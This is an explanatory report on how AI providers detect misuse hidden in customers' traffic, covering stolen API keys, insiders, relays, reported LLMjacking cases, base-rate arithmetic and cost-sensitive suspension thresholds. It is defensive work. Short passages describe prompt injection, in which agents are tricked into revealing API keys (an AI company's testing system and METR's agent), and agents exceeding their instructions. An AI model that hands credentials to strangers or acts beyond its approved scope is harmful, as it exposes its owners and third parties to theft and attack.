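# Detecting AI misuse hidden inside legitimate organizational traffic

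## What does it mean for misuse to hide in an organization's AI traffic?

AI providers, the companies that run large AI models and enforce their usage rules, sell much of their service to organizations that build the models into products and internal tools. Misuse hides in an organization's traffic when harmful requests reach the model through that customer's account, mixed in with its ordinary work. The sender may be a thief, an employee, a member of the public using the customer's product, or a stranger to whom the customer resells access. The provider has to find a small number of harmful requests in a large volume of business use and then work out who is behind them.

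In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs its support assistant on a rented model. The retailer's software signs each request with an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it send requests billed and attributed to the retailer's account. The account handles a million requests a day. One day, 4,000 of them come from an intruder who has a copy of the key and is using the model to help break into other companies' networks. The intruder's requests carry the same valid key as the rest. If they are about as long as the shoppers' requests, they account for about 0.4 percent of the day's bill, which a busy retailer could easily overlook. Some of the 4,000 may be harmful on their face, and the provider might well notice those, but the retailer would appear to be the attacker.

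### From the end user to the provider

The chain starts with an end user, here a shopper typing into a chat window. The shopper sees one conversation and often doesn't know which model is answering. Even users who feel sure can be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's own account of abuse on its service, two Chinese AI developers silently forwarded some of their users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude while the users thought they were using the developers' own models.

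The retailer runs the application and knows far more about the shopper than any company that handles the request later, including the login, the order history and perhaps a payment card. The retailer mostly decides how much of this to pass on. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, made by hashing a username or email address into a code that stays the same for that user without revealing the name. OpenAI does not require this, and passing on user IDs is also optional under Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. A provider can use these identifiers to tell shoppers apart, though not to name them. If the retailer does not send them, all of its shoppers' requests appear to come from the retailer itself.

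The next units are the key and the organization account, which belongs to a business customer and usually holds many users, applications and keys. Large customers subdivide this account. Anthropic lets an organization create up to 100 workspaces by default, each with its own members, keys, resource limits and service accounts (identities for software rather than people). The customer can use Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* to break down its usage by key and workspace, hour by hour. A customer with one key per application can see that its support assistant's key was unusually busy on Tuesday night, but a customer that uses the same key in a dozen programs can't tell which program was busy. The usage counts don't show who was using the key in either case.

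Many organizations use a model through a cloud platform, and who can see their traffic then depends on the platform and the contract. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own infrastructure, does not make customers' prompts and outputs available to OpenAI, and does its own abuse monitoring. Google's arrangements vary by model. For models it designates "Advanced AI", which include OpenAI's GPT Astra, both Google and the model's maker run automated tools over the logged requests, unless the maker has approved an exemption. For two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must agree to share the data with Anthropic. So OpenAI's tools may be able to scan a company's prompts to an OpenAI model if they go through Google, but not if they go through Microsoft. Where the model's maker cannot see the traffic, the platform is in effect the provider, since it does the monitoring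 and enforcement.

The provider sees the key, the account, any identifier the customer chose to send and, where the contract allows, the text itself. It can also notice the same unusual behaviour in fifty customers' accounts, while each of those customers sees only its own. But it does not have the retailer's login records or staff list, and it may have only a vague idea of what the retailer's software is for.

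### How harmful requests get in

"Responsible" can mean either answerable under a contract or having carried out the activity. The contractual meaning is simple. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for the resulting fees, and require it to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has compromised the account. OpenAI's services agreement (2025) has a similar rule, which extends to people who reach the model through the customer's application. The customer is therefore contractually responsible however the harmful activity entered its traffic, even if someone else carried it out. Misattribution means assigning harmful activity to a party that did not carry it out, and each route of entry can lead to a different version of that mistake.

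In stolen-access misuse, an outsider uses a genuine customer's key, session or login, so the misuse appears to come from the customer. Anthropic counts this disguise among the things a thief gains, along with the key's resale value and computing at someone else's expense. The customer may be partly to blame. Anthropic says the stolen access that feeds the resale trade comes most often from customers who accidentally exposed their own keys, for instance in public code. A provider that mistakes this carelessness for an attack will act against the customer instead of the thief.

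An insider already has access and doesn't need to steal it. In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, a review of methods used against card fraud, telephone fraud and similar crimes, Bolton and Hand (2002) mention telephone-company employees who sold information to criminals, and they regard insiders as a cause of fraud in every field. With AI, the insider might be one of the retailer's developers, running a private scheme on the company's key during working hours. The developer is responsible, but from outside the traffic looks like company business. If several people share a login, which OpenAI forbids, suspicion can also fall on the wrong colleague.

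The customer's end users are a third source of misuse, and for a consumer product they are by far the largest group. A shopper who coaxes a retailer's support assistant into writing a phishing email has misused the model, but the request carries the retailer's name. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organization sends no identifiers for individual users, enough suspicious activity can lead to the whole organization losing access to the models concerned. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user in question, after human review and warnings. The retailer must still watch for repeat abuse, because a blocked shopper can open a new account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* notes this and warns that repeated violations can end access for everyone in the organization. Abuse by insiders and abuse by end users are both first-party misuse, meaning harmful use by the account holder or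 by someone it authorized.

A relay is a customer that passes other people's requests to the model. Many do this openly. The software company Vercel, for example, runs a gateway that sends requests to several providers. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how Vercel's customers can include an anonymous marker for each end user, so that a provider can act against one user without affecting the rest. Covert relays make many strangers look like one ordinary business. Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit unapproved resale. The relay's operator and any users doing harm are responsible, while the other users may simply want cheap access for ordinary work.

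A front company's account exists for the misuse, and the name on it may be invented. Anthropic reports proxy services that opened thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and combined them with keys stolen from real businesses. Anyone tracing such a service's traffic would find some invented names and some that belong to victims.

The last route is through an agent, a program in which the model takes actions such as running code or sending messages. An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic describes an intruder who did this to an AI company's automated testing system and obtained its keys. This kind of misuse does not fit well into either the stolen-access or the first-party category. Whoever planted the instructions is responsible for the hijacked agent's actions, but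 the requests come from the customer's own software and use the customer's own key, which nobody needs to have stolen.

An agent can also exceed its instructions with no outsider involved. In that case, it may be that no one intended the harm, and blame is hard to divide between the company that deployed the agent and the provider that trained the model. At least for sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI puts the practical burden on the deploying company. It advises customers to check each action the agent proposes against the approved scope, refuse unauthorized actions, and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to approve. The provider could see much the same requests whether the agent exceeded that scope on its own or an employee told it to.

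### Superimposed and subscription fraud

Telephone companies faced a version of this problem decades ago, and their terms apply fairly well here. Bolton and Hand describe the two most common kinds of telephone fraud. In subscription fraud, someone obtains a phone line, often with false details, and never intends to pay. Every call on that line is fraudulent. In superimposed fraud, someone uses a genuine customer's line without permission, for example by cloning a mobile phone, so the fraudulent calls are mixed in with the real ones. Subscription fraud is eventually discovered because the bill goes unpaid. Superimposed fraud can last a long time, and usually comes to light when the customer finds calls on the bill that they didn't make.

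The intruder with the retailer's key is committing superimposed fraud, while a front company is closer to subscription fraud. The intruder's requests might stand out against the retailer's history of legitimate use. A front company has no such history, so a detector has to compare it with other customers or look at how it signed up. The right responses differ too. The provider can close a front company's account without harming anyone who deserves protection. For the retailer, replacing the stolen key would stop the 4,000 bad requests, whereas closing the account would also stop 996,000 good ones.

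The analogy to telephone fraud is weaker in three ways. A household can read its phone bill and spot a call to a country where it knows no one, but nobody at the retailer can read a million requests. An unpaid bill exposes a telephone fraudster, but a front company with a harmful purpose may pay on time every month, because it harms third parties rather than the provider's revenue. And some first-party misuse resembles superimposed fraud but involves no theft. A rogue developer's requests are mixed in with the company's real work just as an intruder's are, so finding the odd requests doesn't show which of the two sent them.

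Bolton and Hand also mention "tumbling", in which a cloned handset changes its serial number from call to call, so that successive calls are attributed to different legitimate customers and no single account looks unusual. According to Anthropic, some thieves of AI keys similarly rotate among several stolen keys. The harm within each account is then small and becomes large only when added up across accounts, which the provider is better placed to do than any of its customers.

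### The vocabulary of detection

A detector gives each case a suspicion score, and someone has to decide how high a score deserves attention. The table uses the retailer's million requests again, on the assumption that all 4,000 of the intruder's requests are harmful and the rest are harmless. A hypothetical detector flags 10,000 requests, 3,000 of them the intruder's.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
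|---|---|---|
| Label | The recorded verdict on a past case, harmful or innocent | An investigator's note that a request was the intruder's |
| Threshold | The score above which the detector flags a case | The score that 10,000 requests exceed |
| True positive | A harmful case that the detector flags | 3,000 requests |
| False positive | An innocent case that the detector flags | 7,000 requests |
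| Base rate | Share of all scored cases that are truly harmful | 4,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.4% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent cases that the detector flags | 7,000 of 996,000, or about 0.7% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | 3,000 of 10,000, or 30% |

The false positive rate and precision both reflect innocent requests flagged by mistake, and they are easy to confuse. This detector flags fewer than one in a hundred innocent requests, but most of the requests it flags are innocent because innocent requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Raising the threshold would usually remove some of the 7,000 false alarms, but the detector would also miss more harmful requests than the 1,000 it already misses.

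All of these figures depend on what counts as a case. The base rate here is 0.4 percent if each request is a case. If each key is a case, the retailer's only key is compromised, and the provider's base rate is the share of all its customers' keys that are compromised. Readers can learn little from a detector's advertised accuracy unless they know whether it was measured per request or per key.

Labels are the weakest part of the scheme, because the table assumes that someone knows the truth about every request, and in practice no one does. Bolton and Hand note that unnoticed fraud is recorded as legitimate, and that people sometimes report legitimate transactions as fraud. A company that trains a detector on such records builds some of its past errors into the detector, and the company generally cannot tell how many frauds it has missed. Bolton and Hand add that statistical analysis alone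 can seldom establish fraud, so a high score is only a reason to investigate.

### Is it harmful, who is doing it, and what should be done?

A flagged request raises all of these questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which outlines how the company's investigators work, lists detection, investigation, attribution and disruption as separate steps, with attribution only "where the evidence allows".

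Requests can be clearly harmful even when the sender is unknown, as with the 4,000 requests. Conversely, a thief may use a stolen key only for harmless programming. The provider still has good reason to step in, because the access is unauthorized. Sometimes even a careful reader can learn little from the content. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps that deceived paying users. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing product, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

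However, the first two questions partly depend on each other. Probing a server for weaknesses is legitimate if the server's owner hired the tester and an attack otherwise, so a provider may need to know who is asking to judge whether a request to do it is harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work.

The provider often has to decide what to do before it knows who sent the requests, and it must weigh the consequences of each option as well as the facts. Anthropic's terms allow for this by letting the company suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. An intruder is neither a customer nor a user, but the belief only has to be reasonable. Anthropic could therefore suspend the retailer's whole account, including the support assistant, because of the 4,000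 requests without first establishing who sent them.

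## How do attackers end up working through someone else's account?

The retailer's intruder is hypothetical, but real intruders have worked in much the same way, some of them for weeks. They find a key that a customer left in a public place, take one from a system they have already broken into, or buy one from another thief, so they don't usually have to break into the provider. Anthropic describes several such intruders in its September 2026 account of misuse, and says they took the keys from its customers, not from Anthropic.

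A thief can resell a stolen key, use it for free computing, or use it to disguise their activity as the owner's, but it is hard to take full advantage of all three. Selling the key to many buyers or running a large workload on it creates a jump in usage that may reveal the theft. A thief who mainly wants cover has to keep their usage small compared with the owner's, so how much anyone can take unnoticed depends a lot on the owner's own traffic.

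### Intruders behind a customer's name

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic, which labels this person GTG-50029, says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist searched public software containers (packaged applications that developers share online) for keys left inside, checked which ones worked, and switched among those that did. Anthropic says this let the requests blend in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations and got inside at least 14. One political campaign platform alone lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

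For detection, the most interesting part of this case is how the hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic does not state how many keys the hacktivist had, how many requests went through each, or how many the owners normally sent. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the requests were well hidden or whether nobody was looking.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In several break-ins, they stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors, so the key's owner might have found nothing wrong on its own network. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an online identity service. They also kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, and one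 of them continued building an online shop for stolen payment cards.

Three weeks is a long time for attackers this fast. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider that took even a day to spot the key behind an attack like that would have been too late to protect the victim.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel booking and financial technology platforms, tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys. The keys gave access to models from several providers. The intruder switched to them automatically and used them to keep attacking the company, as well as unrelated targets. Requests used in the attacks on the company would have carried its own key and concerned its own systems, so to a provider they could look much like a business testing its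 defences. The intruder then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed. It does not say how many requests the intruder sent on the stolen keys or how long it took for someone to cut them off.

These accounts come only from Anthropic, which does not name the keys' owners or say whether any of them had noticed something odd.

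### METR's three weeks

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published the clearest account of heavy legitimate use hiding a thief. The account describes a theft that METR suffered in March 2026.

One of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had deliberately put the page for controlling them on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the program, much of which AI had written, contained a flaw that silently turned the login off. The page was open to anyone for several days, and the server held a key to METR's general account for publicly available models. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker found this site and asked an agent for the key, which the agent provided.

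Over the next three weeks, the thief used up credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money. METR believes the thief did not access any sensitive information.

METR offers several reasons for not having noticed. Its evaluations use very large numbers of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter usage, so its staff were used to high volumes. From large-scale tests of unreleased models, they were also used to frequent strange errors, including rate-limit errors, which normally mean that an account is sending too much too quickly. Many of the errors were spurious, so staff had learned not to read much into them. At the time, METR's internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all its users. Finally, METR was using free credits, so it had no budget to exceed, and it could not set a spending limit on that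 kind of key.

A large business could easily have the first of these problems, and perhaps the habit of ignoring errors too. Free credits are less common, and they left METR with no bill to check, which is the usual safeguard against superimposed fraud.

The theft ended when METR recognized that a large increase in usage was not part of any evaluation. Staff traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the credentials on it and told the model's developer. METR mentions no warning from the developer, which suggests but doesn't prove that the developer's own monitoring also missed the theft. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can, begun monitoring for unusual key usage, and tried to remove uninformative alerts.

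METR itself said the increase was not subtle, but for three weeks nobody there compared the usage with the list of evaluations that were supposed to be running. A provider would struggle to make that comparison because it does not have the list. At most, it could have asked METR whether the extra traffic was expected.

METR does not give its normal usage, so the thief's share of the total is unknown. It also doesn't say what the thief used the models for. The thief may have been reselling access, attacking someone, or just writing software.

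### Loud thefts

The three developers at a small software company in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone who had apparently stolen the company's API key ran up charges of $82,314.44. These figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers, which is also the source for Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), a Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. By early March, Google had not reduced the bill.

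Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports a roughly 455-fold increase in spending, comparing two days of theft with a month of normal use. Daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, from about $6 to about $41,000.

METR's thief used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, or about $29,000 a day, which is some 70 percent of the daily rate in the Mexican case. Yet METR took weeks to recognize the theft, while the other company was facing bankruptcy after two days. The difference probably comes mostly from how much each victim normally used and whether it was paying for that usage.

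The security company CrowdStrike investigated a much faster theft, described in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). In May 2026, an intruder with a long-term key to a company's cloud account tried to use the AI models available there. The first attempts failed, partly because nobody had filled in a required form about the intended use. The intruder gained administrator rights and then, it seems, submitted the form. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the cloud service throttled the account. The missing form suggests that the company had not been using those models, in which case the intruder had no ordinary AI traffic to hide in.

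CrowdStrike thinks the intruder was reselling access. The requests varied widely in length and went to many models in many regions, as one would expect from many unrelated buyers. The intruder's traffic also included tiny messages, mostly to one large model in one region, probably to check that the service was still working. CrowdStrike discusses the case alongside "cost harvesting", which MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques involving AI systems, defines as running up a victim's bill to cause financial harm. But if the intruder was reselling access, the cost to the victim was more likely a side effect. Shivam (2026) points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike gives no final bill, so the size of that cost is unknown. Some of the requests also produced errors, so it is unclear how many the models answered.

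Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the largest sum. In cases it handled, thieves connected exposed credentials to a reselling service within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and contained the abuse. Unit 42 does not name a victim, give dates, or say clearly whether the sum comes from one incident or several.

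Unit 42 attributes losses on this scale partly to how providers charge. Many set no usage limit, to avoid interrupting their customers' work, and send the bill at the end of a cycle. Thieves who take over a developer's whole account, rather than just a key, can also remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

Even the spending limits that customers set may not hold. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer who had forgotten about a publicly visible key. An attacker used it to send 60,000 requests and exceeded a $1,400 spending cap. When the customer asked on Reddit for similar stories, a user in Japan reported that a $44,000 bill had grown to $128,000 even after they paused the service.

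### Where the keys come from

Researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for taking over someone else's paid access to large language models. They had found thieves using stolen credentials for all the major cloud AI services and sending requests through an intermediary server. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the unknown members of one such operation, a network it calls Storm-2139, and it named four of them the following February. According to Microsoft, the network used credentials that customers had exposed to get into AI accounts, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

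Thieves now search for exposed keys on a very large scale. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Many stolen keys end up with covert relays, which rotate through them until each is exhausted. Replacing a stolen key doesn't always end the theft. Anthropic describes malware, disguised as software for cheap AI access, that stays on the victim's computer and sends the thief each new login.

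A thief can often get more from a gateway than from a single app. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source program that lets an organization send requests to many providers' models through one point, so a LiteLLM server may hold keys for several providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key, so a stranger could have run up the owner's bill without stealing a key.

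Attackers also compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they published malicious versions that stole credentials from the computers where LiteLLM ran. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a stolen archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 records from automated software-building systems at 2,488 business domains. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack may have exposed 434,000 such systems. That estimate nearly matches the number of files in the archive, so it may be a count of files instead of systems, in which case it is much too high.

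The attack in October began with a mistake five months earlier. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set out the sequence for the company:

- On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
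- On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system. There the attacker found a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code, and went on to collect further credentials, looking mainly for keys to AI models.
- On October 21, the attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM through the company's own publishing process. One engineer's stolen token started the release and another's approved it. Jensen and Wang think the attacker did this to keep the audit logs quiet.

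Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, adds figures from Wiz, a Google-owned cloud-security company. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available on the main public index of Python software. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times.

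The time between exposure and use varies widely. Unit 42 has seen thieves use exposed credentials within minutes, while LiteLLM's master key apparently went unused for more than four months. Seeing nothing unusual in the week after a leak is therefore weak evidence that no thief has a copy of the key.

### What the known cases leave out

The published cases are a poor sample of stolen-access misuse. The table shows how each theft was discovered, where anyone has reported it. It includes one further case, from *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), in which a software architect opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of usage they had not authorized.

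| Theft | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist, several keys (Anthropic) | A month | Not stated |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, one key (Anthropic) | About three weeks | Not stated |
| AI company's keys (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Free credits (METR) | Three weeks | METR realized the usage was not part of an evaluation |
| Developers in Mexico (Tech Newsday) | About two days | The charges |
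| Cloud account (CrowdStrike) | Two minutes, then a trickle | Not stated |
| Nearly $1 million in charges (Unit 42) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Software architect (Kirk) | Not stated | The bill |

In five of the eight cases, the public doesn't know how the thief was discovered. In the other three, the customer noticed, in two of them because of the money.

Each source also had its own reasons for publishing. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical misuse. CrowdStrike and Unit 42 hear about thefts from clients who pay for monitoring or already know that something is wrong, and both companies sell protection against the problem. Small developers post on Reddit when a bill threatens to ruin them. A theft as small as the hypothetical retailer's would probably not become public in any of these ways.

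The articles also describe some of the same incidents. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* cites three recent losses: nearly $1 million at one organization, $25,000 for a software architect and $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organization. The first is probably Unit 42's case, the second is Kirk's case, and the testing organization is plainly METR. Counting articles would therefore greatly overestimate the number of well-documented thefts.

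The known durations of three weeks or a month may not be typical of quiet thefts. Thefts that are still going on are missing from the record, which makes the typical theft look shorter than it is. Long thefts may be overrepresented, though, because they give victims more chances to notice. Thefts that were stopped quickly are probably missing too. Okta reports that some AI providers detect this kind of abuse and automatically log the affected users out and remove their stored payment cards, and a theft that ends that way may never be reported publicly.

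The known cases give some idea of what undetected ones look like. The intruders in Anthropic's cases may have drawn attention because they were breaking into other organizations, and the bill-shock cases drew attention because of their cost. A thief who used a large company's key for a modest amount of ordinary programming would neither attack other organizations nor run up a conspicuous bill. Reselling can produce similar traffic if the seller spreads the buyers thinly over many keys.

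Nobody knows how many such thefts there are. The March attack on LiteLLM exposed credentials at some 2,500 organizations, but only a handful of thefts anywhere have been publicly described in detail. Some of those organizations will have replaced their keys in time, and thieves may never have used some of the others. In the remaining cases, the owner may not have noticed the theft, or may have noticed and not disclosed it. The October attack has left the same uncertainty. Five days after the malicious release, Wiz had already reported that the attacker was testing stolen logins, but Martin found that no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

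## Why do accurate detectors still flag mostly innocent customers?

Most of the requests that the retailer's detector flagged were innocent, even though the intruder sent 1 in 250 of the requests it scored. To find thefts nobody has reported, a provider must screen all its customers, and harmful use is probably much rarer among them.

Nobody knows the true rate of harmful use, so the numbers in this example are invented. An organization-day is everything one organization account does in one day. A provider scores 1,000,000 organization-days, and 100 of them include harmful use. Its detector flags 95 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the innocent ones.

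The detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent organization-days, which produces 9,999 false alerts alongside 95 true ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,094 alerts are correct.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the precision for any such numbers. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the detector flags) and f the false positive rate. Then:

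precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and flagged. In the example, the result is 95 / (95 + 9,999), so 0.94 percent of flagged cases are harmful.

The alert is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a given organization-day was harmful by d/f, which is 95. But those odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alert, so they rise only to 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105.

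Catching all 100 harmful cases would raise precision only to 0.99 percent. For half the alerts to be correct, false alerts would have to fall from 9,999 to 95, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.0095 percent, or 1 in 10,500. For nine in ten to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

The provider also screens the same innocent companies every day. If each day's result were independent, a company with a 1 percent daily chance of a false alert would have a 26 percent chance of at least one in a month and a 97 percent chance in a year. In practice, false alerts probably cluster on customers whose work is unusual, so most companies would have a lower chance than this and a few would have a much higher one.

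### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that watches computers for break-ins. He imagined a small site whose machines log 1,000,000 records a day, counted every ten records as one event, and supposed that two of the resulting 100,000 events were intrusions. If the software flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, even if the software caught every intrusion.

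Axelsson compared this target with the published test results he could find. The systems he classed as anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to the target. Those results are very old, but the arithmetic behind the target hasn't changed.

He also doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, steel mills and large ships. Those studies suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its alerts were false. METR's staff, who had learned to discount error messages, fit this pattern.

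The argument needs adjusting for AI accounts. Axelsson assumed brief intrusions, though he noted that someone posing as a legitimate user might leave traces in many more records. A thief who uses a key for three weeks gives the provider 21 daily chances to notice. If the provider raised its threshold until it had only a 20 percent chance of catching the thief on any one day, and the days were independent, it would still catch 99 percent of such thieves within three weeks. The days aren't independent, since a thief who is well hidden one day is probably still hidden the next. Even so, a provider looking for long thefts can accept a lower daily detection rate in return for far fewer false alarms.

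The base rate also varies between groups of customers. Suppose the provider runs the same detector only on accounts whose keys have just appeared in a public leak, and 5 percent of those accounts are being used by a thief. Precision then rises from 0.94 percent to 83 percent.

Finally, Axelsson's security officer has to handle every alarm personally. A provider can have software recheck the alerts before anyone sees them, so its first detector can be much less precise than Axelsson required.

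### How sure does a provider need to be?

Low precision doesn't by itself make it wrong to act on an alert, because the two kinds of mistake may have very different costs. Suppose that the provider's only possible action is to suspend the account. Let p be the probability that the account is being used for harm, C_FP the cost of suspending an innocent customer, and C_FN the harm that a suspension would have prevented. Suspending has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Suspending is cheaper when the second is larger, which is when:

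p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If suspending an innocent account is as bad as doing nothing about a harmful one, the provider should suspend when harm is more likely than not. If doing nothing about a harmful account is nine times as bad, the provider should suspend when the probability of harm is above 10 percent.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version and applies it to payment cards. In its example, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2 percent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 3.8 percent, even though most of the payments it refuses near that threshold will be genuine.

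In the invented example, suspending every flagged account would be worthwhile only if a missed case did more than about 105 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. The provider can do better by using the probability of misuse for each alert, since some alerts are much stronger evidence than others.

A detector's score may not be a real probability, however. Developers often train detectors on data with a much higher share of harmful examples than occurs in practice, because there would otherwise be too few to learn from. Elkan shows how to correct for the difference, assuming that harmful cases look the same in training as in practice and that innocent cases do too. If half the training examples were harmful and the detector gives a case a 90 percent probability of harm, the corrected probability at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 0.09 percent. A provider that suspended accounts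 with that score would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time.

The costs in the formula are hard to estimate. For an AI provider, C_FP includes lost fees, staff time spent on the appeal, and the business of customers who leave. The innocent firm may lose much more. If the retailer's support assistant stops working, staff have to answer shoppers themselves, and a company that has built its whole product on the model may have nothing to sell until it regains access. C_FN includes the stolen usage and the damage to outsiders, such as the organizations that the hacktivist broke into. Others bear much of both costs, so a provider that considers only its own losses will probably choose the wrong threshold. It isn't obvious whether it will suspend too many accounts or too few.

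Rare catastrophic harm is especially hard to price. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $50,000 and a missed case could cost $10 billion. With those numbers, the formula gives a suspension threshold of 1 in 200,000. The base rate in the example, 1 in 10,000, is already above that threshold, so the formula implies that the provider should suspend every customer without running the detector.

The error is to treat every harmful case as a catastrophe. Ignoring all other harm, if 1 in 10,000 harmful cases would lead to a catastrophe, catastrophes add $1 million to the average cost of a missed case, and the threshold is about 5 percent. If the figure is 1 in 100,000, they add $100,000 and the threshold is 33 percent. Nobody has the records to choose between those two figures. Card companies can at least look up what past frauds cost, but even so, *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud*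 (2019) quotes the view that "the cost of a fraud is not easy to define."

### What card fraud shows about false alarms

Banks have more experience than AI providers with this trade-off. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce false alarms at BBVA, a large Spanish bank. BBVA gave them its fraud reports and about 900 million card transactions from roughly three years. Their software generated more than 200 features for each transaction, many of them about the card's history, such as its average purchase and the number of merchants where it had been used. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and tested it on 1.852 million transactions.

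At first they set the threshold to catch at least 89 percent of frauds, about the same share as BBVA's existing system caught. Precision rose from 0.117 to 0.41, and false positives fell by more than 80 percent. However, the total cost to the bank rose by about half. The new model missed only slightly more frauds than the old system, but the ones it missed were much larger.

The researchers then gave large payments more weight by multiplying each transaction's score by its amount before choosing a threshold. This version had 54 percent fewer false positives than BBVA's system and cost about €190,000 less, but its precision was only about 0.22.

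| System | False positives | Their cost | Missed frauds | Their cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The second threshold looks better partly because Wedge and colleagues assigned a low cost to false positives. They assumed that half of the wrongly blocked sales would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose its 1.75 percent fee on the rest, so a false positive on a €100 purchase costs the bank less than €1. This leaves out the shopper's embarrassment and the merchant's lost sale. If every false positive cost a flat €7.12 or more, the first threshold would be cheaper. The assumed cost varies between sources and can matter more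 than the choice of model. Elkan's example uses $20, whereas *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) treats a false alert as costing about as much as a phone call to the cardholder.

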